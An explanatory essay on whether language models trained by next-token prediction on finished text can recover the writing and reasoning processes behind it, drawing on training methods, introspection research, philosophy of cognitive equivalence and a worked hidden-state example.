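# Do language models trained on text lack the processes that produced it, and does that matter for creativity?

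## What does it mean to train a model on text alone?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The large ones, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, owe most of their ability to training on enormous amounts of text, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. Most of this is finished text, without the thinking, drafts and failures behind it. The people who wrote it had aims, observed and remembered things, and tried sentences and struck them out. The generating process is whatever produced a text, including all of this. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether a program can pick up anything like this process from the finished text, and about whether it needs to in order to understand or to create. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people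 have different models or different claims in mind.

### Predicting the next word

The basic training method is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain it with the first words of a Douglas Adams title, "So long and thanks for". Given these five words, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified example, the vocabulary has only four words, and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

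The real text continues with "all". The model's score, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word:

loss = −log p(next word | words so far)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.53. A model that had given "all" a probability of 1 would have had a loss of zero.

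A model is a network of numerical weights, billions of them in a large model. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which way to slightly change each weight to lower the average loss, and makes that change. At the next position, the procedure supplies the true text instead of the model's guess, so the input becomes "So long and thanks for all" whatever the model predicted. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. During this kind of training, a model therefore never has to continue from a word it generated.

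Predicting one word at a time amounts to modelling whole texts. The computer scientists Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a text x as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Lowering the loss on each word therefore makes the entire existing text more probable under the model. The formula has no term for the author, so whatever led Adams to his joke affects the loss only through the words he ended up with.

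A model can learn more than habits of phrasing by predicting text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", which takes some arithmetic to complete correctly, and another sentence that can be completed only by knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies that ends in "flowers" carries information about what kinds of thing these are. The same mechanism also passes on errors and prejudices. For example, a model trained on many instances of "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns.

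To write, the program draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less uneven before each draw. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to an even split among the four words. How predictable a model's prose looks therefore depends partly on a setting that someone chooses after training.

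### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model that has had its initial training in next-token prediction and no further training. It continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since web pages contain both. Post-training then turns the base model into something like an assistant. One common step, instruction tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a collection of instructions with good responses. Another uses pairs of possible responses, usually with a person's judgement of which is better, and trains the model towards the preferred one.

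Reinforcement learning makes a larger break. The model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the better attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an unusually bare version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and had it make 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. Every attempt had to contain a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, and then the answer. Simple rules checked two things, whether the answer was right and whether the layout was as required. The algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

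advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, the others score 0, and the layout is always correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts, including those in the reasoning, and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

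In this set-up, the model writes its own reasoning and is judged only on the outcome, whereas in next-token prediction an existing text supplies the correct answer at every word. The model also gets much less feedback. Steve Newman points out in *Process vs. Product*, an essay from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, that training by trial often yields one verdict per task, compared with one per word in prediction.

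The Allen Institute for AI has released a family of models together with all their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of initial training, then 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. For the smaller reasoning model in this family, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million example reasoning traces, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Even at ten thousand tokens each, the traces would total 23 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the initial training. Two other language models generated the traces, so they are not records of human thought.

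Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instruction examples and reasoning traces into the 100-billion-token middle stage of training, before post-training. The result is still a base model by the usual test, because it was trained only to predict text, but some of that text sets out intermediate steps. A recent base model may therefore have been trained only on prediction without having been trained only on finished text.

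### What today's leading models train on

The products most people use have moved further from training on text alone. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The text includes material that other AI models generated, conversations from users who allow it, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. For two later Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a first phase of training on web data, other datasets and synthetic data, then post-training to make each model an assistant. Anthropic also pays workers to choose between responses.

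OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives little detail about the training data and more about the method. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and writes that they learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". This is the developer's own description, and testing how far it holds requires experiments on the results of training by trial and feedback.

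So the leading models of late 2026 are not trained on text alone. Strictly, the question is about base models trained only on finished text, and it applies only partly to the products. Post-training starts from a base model's weights, so anything that prediction failed to teach must either stay missing or come from the images, the example dialogues or the scored attempts.

A chatbot's success on a hard problem may owe more to training on scored attempts than to text prediction. If its stories are dull, that may also be a result of its later training, in which case the dullness is weak evidence about what a base model can do. Tests on base models avoid this confusion, but their results apply to systems that few people use.

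### What a finished proof keeps and leaves out

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is a short example of finished text. Modern textbooks usually present it this way. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. The result must have a prime factor, and that factor cannot be on the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

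A written proof that there are infinitely many primes preserves the statement, the construction, the order of the steps and the reason for each. A reader who has never seen the theorem can therefore check the whole proof and try it on a case. For example, the primes up to 13 multiply to 30,030, and adding one gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, the product of two primes outside the list.

The text of the proof doesn't show how anyone came to think of adding one. It includes no failed attempts or small cases that suggested the pattern, and it doesn't show whether the author was sure of the result before proving it or half expected the primes to run out. It also leaves out how long the work took and why the author wanted to know. The steps are in the order that justifies the result, which may be quite different from the order in which the author discovered them.

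Stories leave out even more of the process, because a plot doesn't include the reasons behind it. *Process vs. Product* gives the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories. GPT-4's training data probably included the stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. The essay makes the same point about computer code, since a working program doesn't show the debugging that went into it. Other kinds of documents do describe work in progress, so these examples don't establish how much of the process is missing from a large collection of text.

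### Three claims that sound like one

When people say that language models lack the process behind the text, they may mean any of the following:

- The process is absent from the training data.
- The model has not learned the process.
- The model has learned some process that does the work, but it is not the human one.

We can test the claim that the process is absent from the training text by looking through the documents when a project like Olmo 3 publishes its data. Finding out whether the model has learned the process takes experiments on the network's behaviour or internal workings. The claim that the model's process differs from ours needs evidence about people as well as the model. None of these three claims follows from another without an extra premise, and people usually disagree about that premise.

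*Process vs. Product* points out that models see finished stories and working code without the editing or debugging behind them, and suggests it is therefore no surprise that they struggle with tasks that take an extended process. This inference assumes that a learner can acquire only what its examples show. That may be true for some skills and false for others, but a description of the training data cannot establish it.

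In the essay's own test case, GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. This is decent evidence that the GPT-4 of that time had not learned to do long multiplication reliably without writing out the steps. However, its training data very likely described the method, since schoolbooks and web pages explain it step by step with worked examples, so the failure is poor evidence that the method was missing from the data.

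Franceschelli and Musolesi, the two computer scientists quoted above, drew a similar inference from the training method in an earlier paper, *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote that language models stop at imitation, the first stage of creative learning, and contain no loop in which they test their own responses and select among them. That is a fair description of how a base model is trained, but we can't tell from the training method alone whether the trained network does anything of the kind internally. Franceschelli and Musolesi also counted the missing loop among the "easy" problems, which a change in training or in the way the model runs might solve, and scoring a model's attempts is roughly that kind of change.

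Evidence that a model works differently from people does not show that it has no process. A computer's processor multiplies whole numbers in binary, which is not how schoolchildren do it, but it still follows a procedure. Equally, a correct product does not show that the processor worked through the decimal digits as a child would.

People who agree that a model's process differs from the human one can also disagree about whether that difference is a defect. *DeepSeek-R1* treats it as something to aim for, arguing that making models copy human reasoning limits their performance and closes off "non-human-like reasoning pathways" that might be better.

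The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) sets out the standard definition in psychology, which is that something is creative if it is both new and valuable. "Valuable" can mean useful, effective or fitting for the task. Many philosophers dispute this definition, partly because it depends only on the product and not on how it came about.

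## Why might the process behind a text be missing from the text?

Two people have set out this argument especially clearly, and both were really asking how soon AI would match human intelligence. Steve Newman wrote *Process vs. Product* in mid-2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written exchange with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, defended a more sweeping version. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

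1. Writing a good story, proof or program takes a process in which the author searches, tests and discards.
2. The finished text shows very little of that process.
3. Nearly all the text that models train on is finished text.
4. Training on text can teach a model a process only if the text shows enough of it.

Therefore, a model trained only to predict text does not learn the process, and will do badly at work that needs it.

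Benson-Tilsen writes, "The discovery process isn't trained." Newman concludes that developers will have to train models on "the iterative process of constructing and refining solutions".

### What writers do before a text is finished

Newman imagines someone writing a textbook. Midway through a chapter, the writer realises that the idea she is about to explain depends on one that her outline places later. She then revises the outline instead of adding to the end of the draft. At other times she might look something up, or change an earlier example so that it prepares the reader for the current paragraph.

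The textbook author is invented, but psychologists had watched real writers do this kind of thing decades earlier. *Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980) describes a typical session. The writer sat in a quiet office with a pencil, paper and a tape recorder, and opened an envelope containing a topic and an audience. One assignment was to write about abortion, pro and con, for *Catholic Weekly*. The writer worked on the essay for about an hour while thinking aloud. Hayes and Flower then studied the transcript, including every "um" and swear word, alongside the essay and any notes.

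The transcripts contained a lot that readers of the essays would not see. Writers set themselves goals, broke them into smaller goals and changed them as they went along. One, writing for a hostile audience, decided that defending herself would be the worst approach and that she should humour her readers. Writers could interrupt anything else they were doing to edit, even in the middle of a sentence. Another writer said "acceptable", immediately called it the wrong word, and replaced it with "important seeming". If only the replacement reached the page, a reader couldn't tell that she had first chosen another word.

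Hayes and Flower also found that people write in different ways. Some plan the entire essay before writing the first sentence, others polish each sentence before thinking about the next, and at least one writer showed no trace of organising. So it is a little misleading to speak of *the* process behind a kind of text. If several processes can produce a decent essay, a learner needs one that works, and it may differ from the one any particular author used.

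Thinking aloud may disturb the writing, so many researchers now use keystroke logging, in which software records every key press and when it happened. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, a study from the American testing organisation ETS, compares people doing these three tasks. When people drafted, they backspaced a lot over false starts and paused longer between words and between sentences. When they edited, they mostly paused for a very long time and then jumped to another place in the text. None of this is visible in the finished text. Someone who retypes an essay produces the same text as the person who composed it, but by a quite different process.

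These studies are good evidence that people write by searching and revising, and that most of this process is missing from the finished text. They don't show that every writer, human or otherwise, has to work this way. Newman considers whether a future model trained on enough finished work could produce a whole textbook by some deep pattern matching. He thinks this unlikely, because it would mean that even years of work on a deep problem only ever produce a remix of earlier work. He calls this an intuition, based on how much computation hard problems seem to need.

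### What people can report about their own thinking

Benson-Tilsen argues that writers rarely describe how they work, and mostly couldn't, so models have few such descriptions to train on. Mathematicians, for example, tidy up the route to a discovery or leave it out. He names three exceptions, George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov, who wrote about how mathematical thinking works. But he argues that even an unusually frank account would omit the many small ideas that a person drops almost as soon as they arise. He guesses that recording all of this properly would take centuries.

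Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) provides the classic evidence that people have poor access to their own thinking. One of its studies asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

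A second experiment is closer to writing because it concerns how words come to mind. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words and later did a word association task. One pair, "ocean–moon", was expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall the pairs. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had some effect.

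Nisbett and Wilson also retell a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had failed to find it for several minutes, Maier would casually set a cord moving, and they typically found it within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Everyone who had first seen a different hint, which Maier had shown to be useless, credited that hint.

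Hadamard is an odd exception to Benson-Tilsen's rule. In a passage that Nisbett and Wilson quote, he recalls that a noise woke him and a solution he had long been looking for appeared "without the slightest instant of reflection". Another French mathematician, Henri Poincaré, had a similar experience as he stepped onto an omnibus. Both men recorded where they were when the answer came to them, but neither could say how he had reached it, so even a large collection of such memoirs would leave out the step that a learner would most like to see.

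However, this evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also accept that people might do better if alerted beforehand and coached to observe their own thoughts. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from knowing the process of deciding. A shopper might not know that position swayed her, yet remember that she compared the knit and then went back to the last pair. This objection is important for the question about training data because a record of the steps could be useful to a learner even if it missed some of the influences on them.

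Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested people under more favourable conditions in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies and told them at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size and traffic noise. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models of decision-making to each participant's choices and compared the resulting weights with the reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for choices between films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

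People were worse at naming the overall method they had used, such as considering only the most important attribute. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Weighing a list of attributes is also an unusually well-defined task, very different from finding a plot or a lemma.

My reading of these results would be simple if people just fell silent when they didn't know.

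Instead, they often supply a plausible reason. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and then, through a trick, receive the one they rejected. Many then explain why they preferred it. Written accounts of thinking must therefore include some stories that their authors made up afterwards in good faith. Together, the studies support Benson-Tilsen's view of how ideas arrive more than his view of the deliberate parts of the work, such as testing a case or giving up on an approach, which people can notice and write down.

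### Process that reaches the page anyway

Many people do write down parts of the process. They post failed attempts on forums and ask what went wrong. Teachers publish worked solutions, scientists keep laboratory notes, and programmers leave behind bug reports and change histories. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work on a theorem together in the comments, where anyone can still read the false starts. Hayes and Flower's article also prints some of what their writers said aloud, including a few phrases the writers discarded.

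Detailed records are much scarcer. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025), in *The KLiCKe Corpus*, released keystroke logs for around 5,000 argumentative essays, each written in up to 30 minutes by an adult in the United States. They note that such public collections are rare. One earlier collection covers 617 Dutch students, and many others have fewer than 100 participants. Even if the 5,000 essays averaged a thousand words, a high estimate for 30 minutes of writing, they would total five million words, about a millionth of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's initial training.

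A keystroke log also misses whatever happens away from the keyboard. Newman makes this point about a Google tool trained on programmers' edits. If a programmer stops to think for five minutes, the log contains only a gap. Forums and worked solutions have a different bias, because people post the attempt that seemed worth asking about and leave out the many they dropped within a second. So text records the larger steps of thinking much better than the small ones.

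A process can also leave traces in a text even when nobody records it. In the data from Tian and colleagues, the essays with higher scores tended to come from writers who paused for less time, deleted a smaller proportion of what they typed and inserted more. They also cite a study of 126 undergraduates in which keystroke measures accounted for 76% of the variance in essay quality. Because of these correlations, a reader can infer something about how an author worked from the quality of the finished essay, but only roughly. The reader might guess that the author paused briefly, but not what she considered while she paused.

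The "ocean–moon" experiment is a better example. The students could not say what had led them to "Tide", but the experimenters found the influence by comparing the answers of students who had memorised the pair with those of students who had not. Next-token prediction rewards a model for finding this sort of pattern, in which earlier words make a later word more likely, even if the author never noticed it. But the model can find the pattern only when the cause, or something that goes with it, is in the text. If a writer thought of "tide" because she could see the harbour from her desk, and never mentioned the harbour, the model has nothing to connect the word to.

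Morris and colleagues measured how much people can work out about a decision from its results. They showed each new participant all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them for accurately estimating the weights behind those choices. For homes, the estimates had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the fitted weights, compared with 0.80 for the people who had made the choices. For films, the figures were about 0.32 and 0.57. The observers missed something the choosers knew, but they recovered a fair amount from the choices alone. They had two large advantages over anyone trying to reconstruct an author's thinking from a novel, since they knew which attributes were involved and saw 100 choices by the same person.

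### Originary and copied ideas

Benson-Tilsen's deeper reason for doubting that text is enough rests on a distinction between two ways of getting an idea. A mind can copy an idea from somewhere, or it can work the idea out for itself, in which case he calls the idea originary. All new ideas are originary, but so are ideas that people independently reinvent. For example, he says a child comes to think of chairs largely independently, rather than mainly copying the concept from adults, and then learns to attach the word "chair" to that concept.

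He thinks language models and image generators don't learn this way. In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he wrote that a model's concepts are mostly "in the data", and that further training mostly adds more of what the data contain.

The chair example supports the argument about missing records less than it seems to. The child also has no record of how anyone first thought of chairs. She learns the concept because she can see chairs and sit on them, and because her brain is good at forming concepts. Benson-Tilsen credits evolution with finding the methods behind this ability, through an enormously rich search. A learner that already has such methods can come up with its own ideas without reading about how other people think. The missing records are a serious problem only for a learner that lacks these methods and would have to learn them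 from text.

Benson-Tilsen sees language models this way. He grants that it would matter if the essential methods were "in the training data well enough", but asks why anyone would believe that they are. Demski agrees that this is where they differ. He says that to defend his side, he has to claim both that the kind of network developers can build is able to represent the important methods, and that the training data represent them well enough for training to select them.

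Demski concedes that a person's writing gives little access to the inner workings of their mind, and that GPT models are not "magical human-simulators" that would predict authors by simulating their brains if the models were large enough. But he expects models to pick up some of the "habits of thought" involved in creative work. In theorem proving, for example, he thinks a model that keeps improving will have to get better at the tactics in its written reasoning, and will eventually need to invent new abstractions for the problem it is working on. This prediction is only partly about base models, because he is also describing models that train on their own attempts.

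Habits of thought are much easier to capture in text than a whole mind. To learn to prove theorems, a student needs habits such as trying a small case first or looking for a counterexample, and Pólya filled books with advice of this kind. She doesn't need to know how long her teacher's brain takes to reabsorb serotonin, which is Benson-Tilsen's example of something people can't discover by introspection. A stronger example from Benson-Tilsen is the "little internal heuristics" that rule out a bad idea before the thinker has properly considered it. These may be much of what makes someone a good mathematician, and they are the habits that people are least able to write down.

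Demski also points to an experiment in which models trained only on examples of an unnamed computer function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write out its code. He takes this as a sign that models can learn ideas that nobody stated in the data. Benson-Tilsen replies that the models only attached a name to elements they already had, like someone learning the word "chair" after forming the concept. Demski finds this reply too convenient, because a critic can always define creativity to exclude whatever models have managed so far. He has a point, but recovering one short function is weak evidence that a model could recover a mathematician's way of working.

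### Incomplete, or too thin to learn from?

Studies of writers and of introspection show that text is an incomplete record of thinking. *Decoding Chinese Pinyin Keystrokes by Comparing Transcription and Composition Tasks*, a keystroke study, warns that the final text alone gives an "incomplete and potentially biased view" of a writer's abilities. But the argument that models lack the process depends on a stronger claim, that text contains too few traces of the process for a model to learn it. Almost every record that anyone learns from is incomplete. Apprentices learn from masters who cannot fully explain what they do, though apprentices can also practise and get corrections, which a base model cannot.

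*Process vs. Product* gives one reason to think that a text holds too few traces of the process behind it. Training gives every word equal weight, so it may push a model to match an author's style as much as to be correct. Newman's example is the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". He says training would treat "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" as equally good, because each differs from the original by one word.

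Newman's account of the loss isn't quite right, because the loss penalizes confident factual mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gives the word "of" a probability of 0.5 because "city" would also have been reasonable after "capital". Its loss on that word is about 0.69. If it is so sure of "Rome" that it gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.01, its loss is about 4.6. Newman's wider worry still holds, because most words in most texts depend very little on hard thinking. He cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. If that offhand figure held for Olmo 3's initial training, roughly 200 to 300 billion tokens would still involve some reasoning. "Too thin" could refer to the small share of the text that involves reasoning or to the total amount of such text, which is very large.

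Newman's multiplication test does not settle the matter. He admits in a note that it was "a bit unfair", because GPT-4 receives numbers in chunks that do not line up with their digits. Benson-Tilsen says his view rests fundamentally on priors, meaning what he would expect before looking at particular results. He argues that piles of scrap steel don't turn into bridges by themselves, and he sees no reason to expect the methods of thought to assemble themselves from text. Demski answers that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. Deciding between them would require a measure of how much of a process a given learner can reconstruct from a given amount of output, and neither offers one.

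## Can a process be recovered from its outputs in principle?

Mathematics can partly settle the question that divides Benson-Tilsen and Demski, since it can show which facts about a source would help predict its output and which would not. Some proofs show that no amount of output could reveal how a system works. But in other cases a predictor does better if it keeps track of something in the source that never appears in the output.

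### What the loss can and cannot reward

Suppose people produce each text x with probability P(x), and a model gives it probability Q(x). The model's average loss is −Σ P(x) log Q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ P(x) log P(x) splits this into two parts:

average loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

H(P), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the texts are to someone who knows exactly how often each one occurs. No model's average loss can be lower than this. D(P‖Q), the divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, which training can reduce. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones for every text.

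For example, suppose the next word after "So long and thanks for" were "all" half the time and "the" the other half. Measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, the entropy of the next word would be 1. A model that gave "all" a probability of 0.8 and "the" 0.2 would have an average loss of about 1.32 bits, of which 0.32 is divergence.

If two very different processes produced the same texts with the same frequencies, any model would have the same loss on both. So a model with zero divergence from those frequencies might work like either process or like neither.

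In practice, no model of human text reaches zero divergence, and a model with a small divergence can still make large mistakes, because the formula weights each mistake by how often it comes up. If one word in a million took real ingenuity to predict, and a model's loss on each of those words was 5 bits higher than it needed to be, its average loss would rise by only 0.000005 bits.

The entropy also depends on the information available to the predictor. If a writer thinks of "tide" because of a harbour she never mentions, the harbour's effect is part of the entropy for a model that has only her text, and no amount of training will remove it.

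### Same answers, different steps

A person who writes 1, 4, 9, 16 may be multiplying each number by itself, or she may be adding successive odd numbers, so that 16 is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7. The two methods always give the same numbers, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. A reader can't tell which method she is using from the squares alone, however many she writes.

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same steps. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that a theory of the mind should aim for strong equivalence. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more exactly, requiring that each state of one system correspond to exactly one state of the other and that the corresponding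 states follow each other in the same order.

Buller borrows an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, so it seems to be repeating its input. Then it returns 126 for the input 6. A rule that fits all six is:

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

The sixth output ruled out the first guess. But a programmer could have written the last step as + (2n − n) instead of + n, and every output would be the same. Flanagan accepted both rules as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they describe different intermediate states, so they can't both be true of the same computer.

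Whether the difference matters depends on which inputs someone will eventually try. A person who multiplies can find that the square of 2.5 is 6.25, while a person who adds odd numbers has no obvious way to begin. The methods are weakly equivalent for whole numbers but not for fractions. Similarly, a model could match all the text it was trained on using a method that fails on problems nobody had written about.

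Timing can provide extra evidence about the steps. Finding the thousandth square takes one multiplication or 999 additions, so the time taken might show which method was used. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits for 1.2 seconds and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. People took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that they checked the whole list even after finding a match. Buller takes this as a warning against assuming that the brain uses the most efficient procedure that fits the results. A model trained on finished text has a harder problem than Sternberg did because the text comes without timings.

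Even timings may not be enough to recover a process. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) examined a long dispute about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. He pointed out that a stored picture explains nothing without an account of what the mind does with it. A theorist can therefore make up for a change in what the mind stores by changing the processing.

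His proof goes as follows. Suppose one theory says that the mind encodes what it sees as a picture I, transforms the picture by a process T, and reads off a response by a process D. Let f be a translation that turns each picture into its own distinct description, and f⁻¹ the translation back. A rival theory can then start from the description f(I) and use these processes:

T* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, translate forward with f

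D* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply D

The rival always gives the same response as the original and passes through matching steps to reach it. Its reaction times also match if it can do the translations within the time each original step takes. Anderson thought this condition was reasonable, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

Anderson applied the idea to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter, such as an R, and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer the further the letter is from upright, which suggests that they are turning a picture in their heads. In a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it a little at a time. In Anderson's alternative, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and angles, including one number for its orientation, and changes that number a little at a time. Both theories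 predict the delay. He argued that assuming the number changes slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming the picture rotates slowly.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he lists is the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. In the two ways of squaring, the steps don't line up, because someone who adds odd numbers to reach 16 passes through 1, 4 and 9, but someone who multiplies 4 by 4 does not.

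The theorem is therefore narrower than it first appears. By Buller's definition, Anderson's two theories are strongly equivalent, because their steps correspond one to one. In this case, behaviour can't reveal the format in which the mind stores the image. Anderson sympathised with people who felt that this distinction becomes almost meaningless when the operations match so closely. He also thought that other evidence, such as simplicity or efficiency, could narrow the options, and that direct observation of the brain could in principle decide between them.

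This problem comes up twice with language models: when a model has only text from which to infer how the writer worked, and when a researcher has only the model's answers from which to infer how the model works. The researcher can address it by recording and altering any part of the network while it runs, an option Anderson lacked, but the model has no such access to the writer.

### The goals behind behaviour

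Writers have aims as well as methods, and aims may be even harder to identify. If a chess player loses most of his games, the same moves could be the mistakes of someone who wants to win or the good choices of someone who wants to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour with whatever skill and bias the person has. If the person's behaviour is π, then p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that fits, because one possible planner ignores the goal and always produces π.

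A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pairing of goal and planner. Any pairing that fits contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairings come very close to this minimum:

- The person has no goal, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
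- The person's goal is to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever satisfies the goal at that moment.
- The person's goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

A sensible account includes the person's real aims and characteristic mistakes, and this extra information requires a longer program. Reversing both the goal and the planner in that account also gives a rival of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of how the person would behave.

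The result about simplicity is less rigorous than the first, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and mathematicians have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the argument is persuasive for the languages people use. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour must add assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

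The absurd pairings do not hinder a model that only has to predict the next word, because they all predict the same words. Representing aims may still be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a goal is usually a much shorter description of a task than a full list of what to do in every situation. Once a model has some idea of how people pursue goals, knowing that an author wants to reassure the reader would help it predict many sentences at once. A model could learn to use aims in this way even if the data did not prove that they were the author's.

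### A source with a hidden state

Prediction can lead a learner to something the data never show directly. Imagine a machine that prints 0s and 1s and is always in one of two states, A or B. In state A it tosses a fair coin. On heads it prints 0 and stays in A, and on tails it prints 1 and moves to B. In state B it always prints 1 and returns to A. A typical stretch of output is 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. The output doesn't label which state produced each symbol.

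The machine spends two thirds of its time in A, because a stay in A lasts two symbols on average and a stay in B lasts one. One third of the symbols are therefore 0s and two thirds are 1s. A predictor that knows only these frequencies has an average loss of:

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits per symbol

A predictor that knows the current state pays 1 bit in A, where the coin decides, and nothing in B:

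(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 0.67 bits per symbol

This is the source's entropy per symbol, so no predictor can do better. The 0.25-bit difference is the divergence that results from the simpler predictor ignoring the state.

A predictor can work out the state from the output alone. The machine is always in A after a 0, so from then on the predictor only has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the machine is in B and the next symbol must be 1. This is a counterexample to a strict version of the argument that training can teach only what the text shows. A 1 on its own does not reveal the state, but the pattern across many symbols does, and a learner that finds this pattern gets a lower loss.

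The lower loss doesn't prove that the learner has found the state, though. A cruder predictor could keep a table of the last few symbols and what usually follows them. Its loss falls quickly as the table gets longer:

| What the predictor uses | Average loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Overall frequencies | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.874 |
| The last two symbols | 0.792 |
| The last ten symbols | 0.675 |
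| The hidden state | 0.667 |

The ten-symbol table fails to identify the state only when all ten symbols are 1s, which happens about once in 32 positions. Its score is almost perfect, even though nothing in it distinguishes odd from even numbers and it is useless in the middle of a long run of 1s. This failure would barely affect an average score but would be obvious in a test on long runs.
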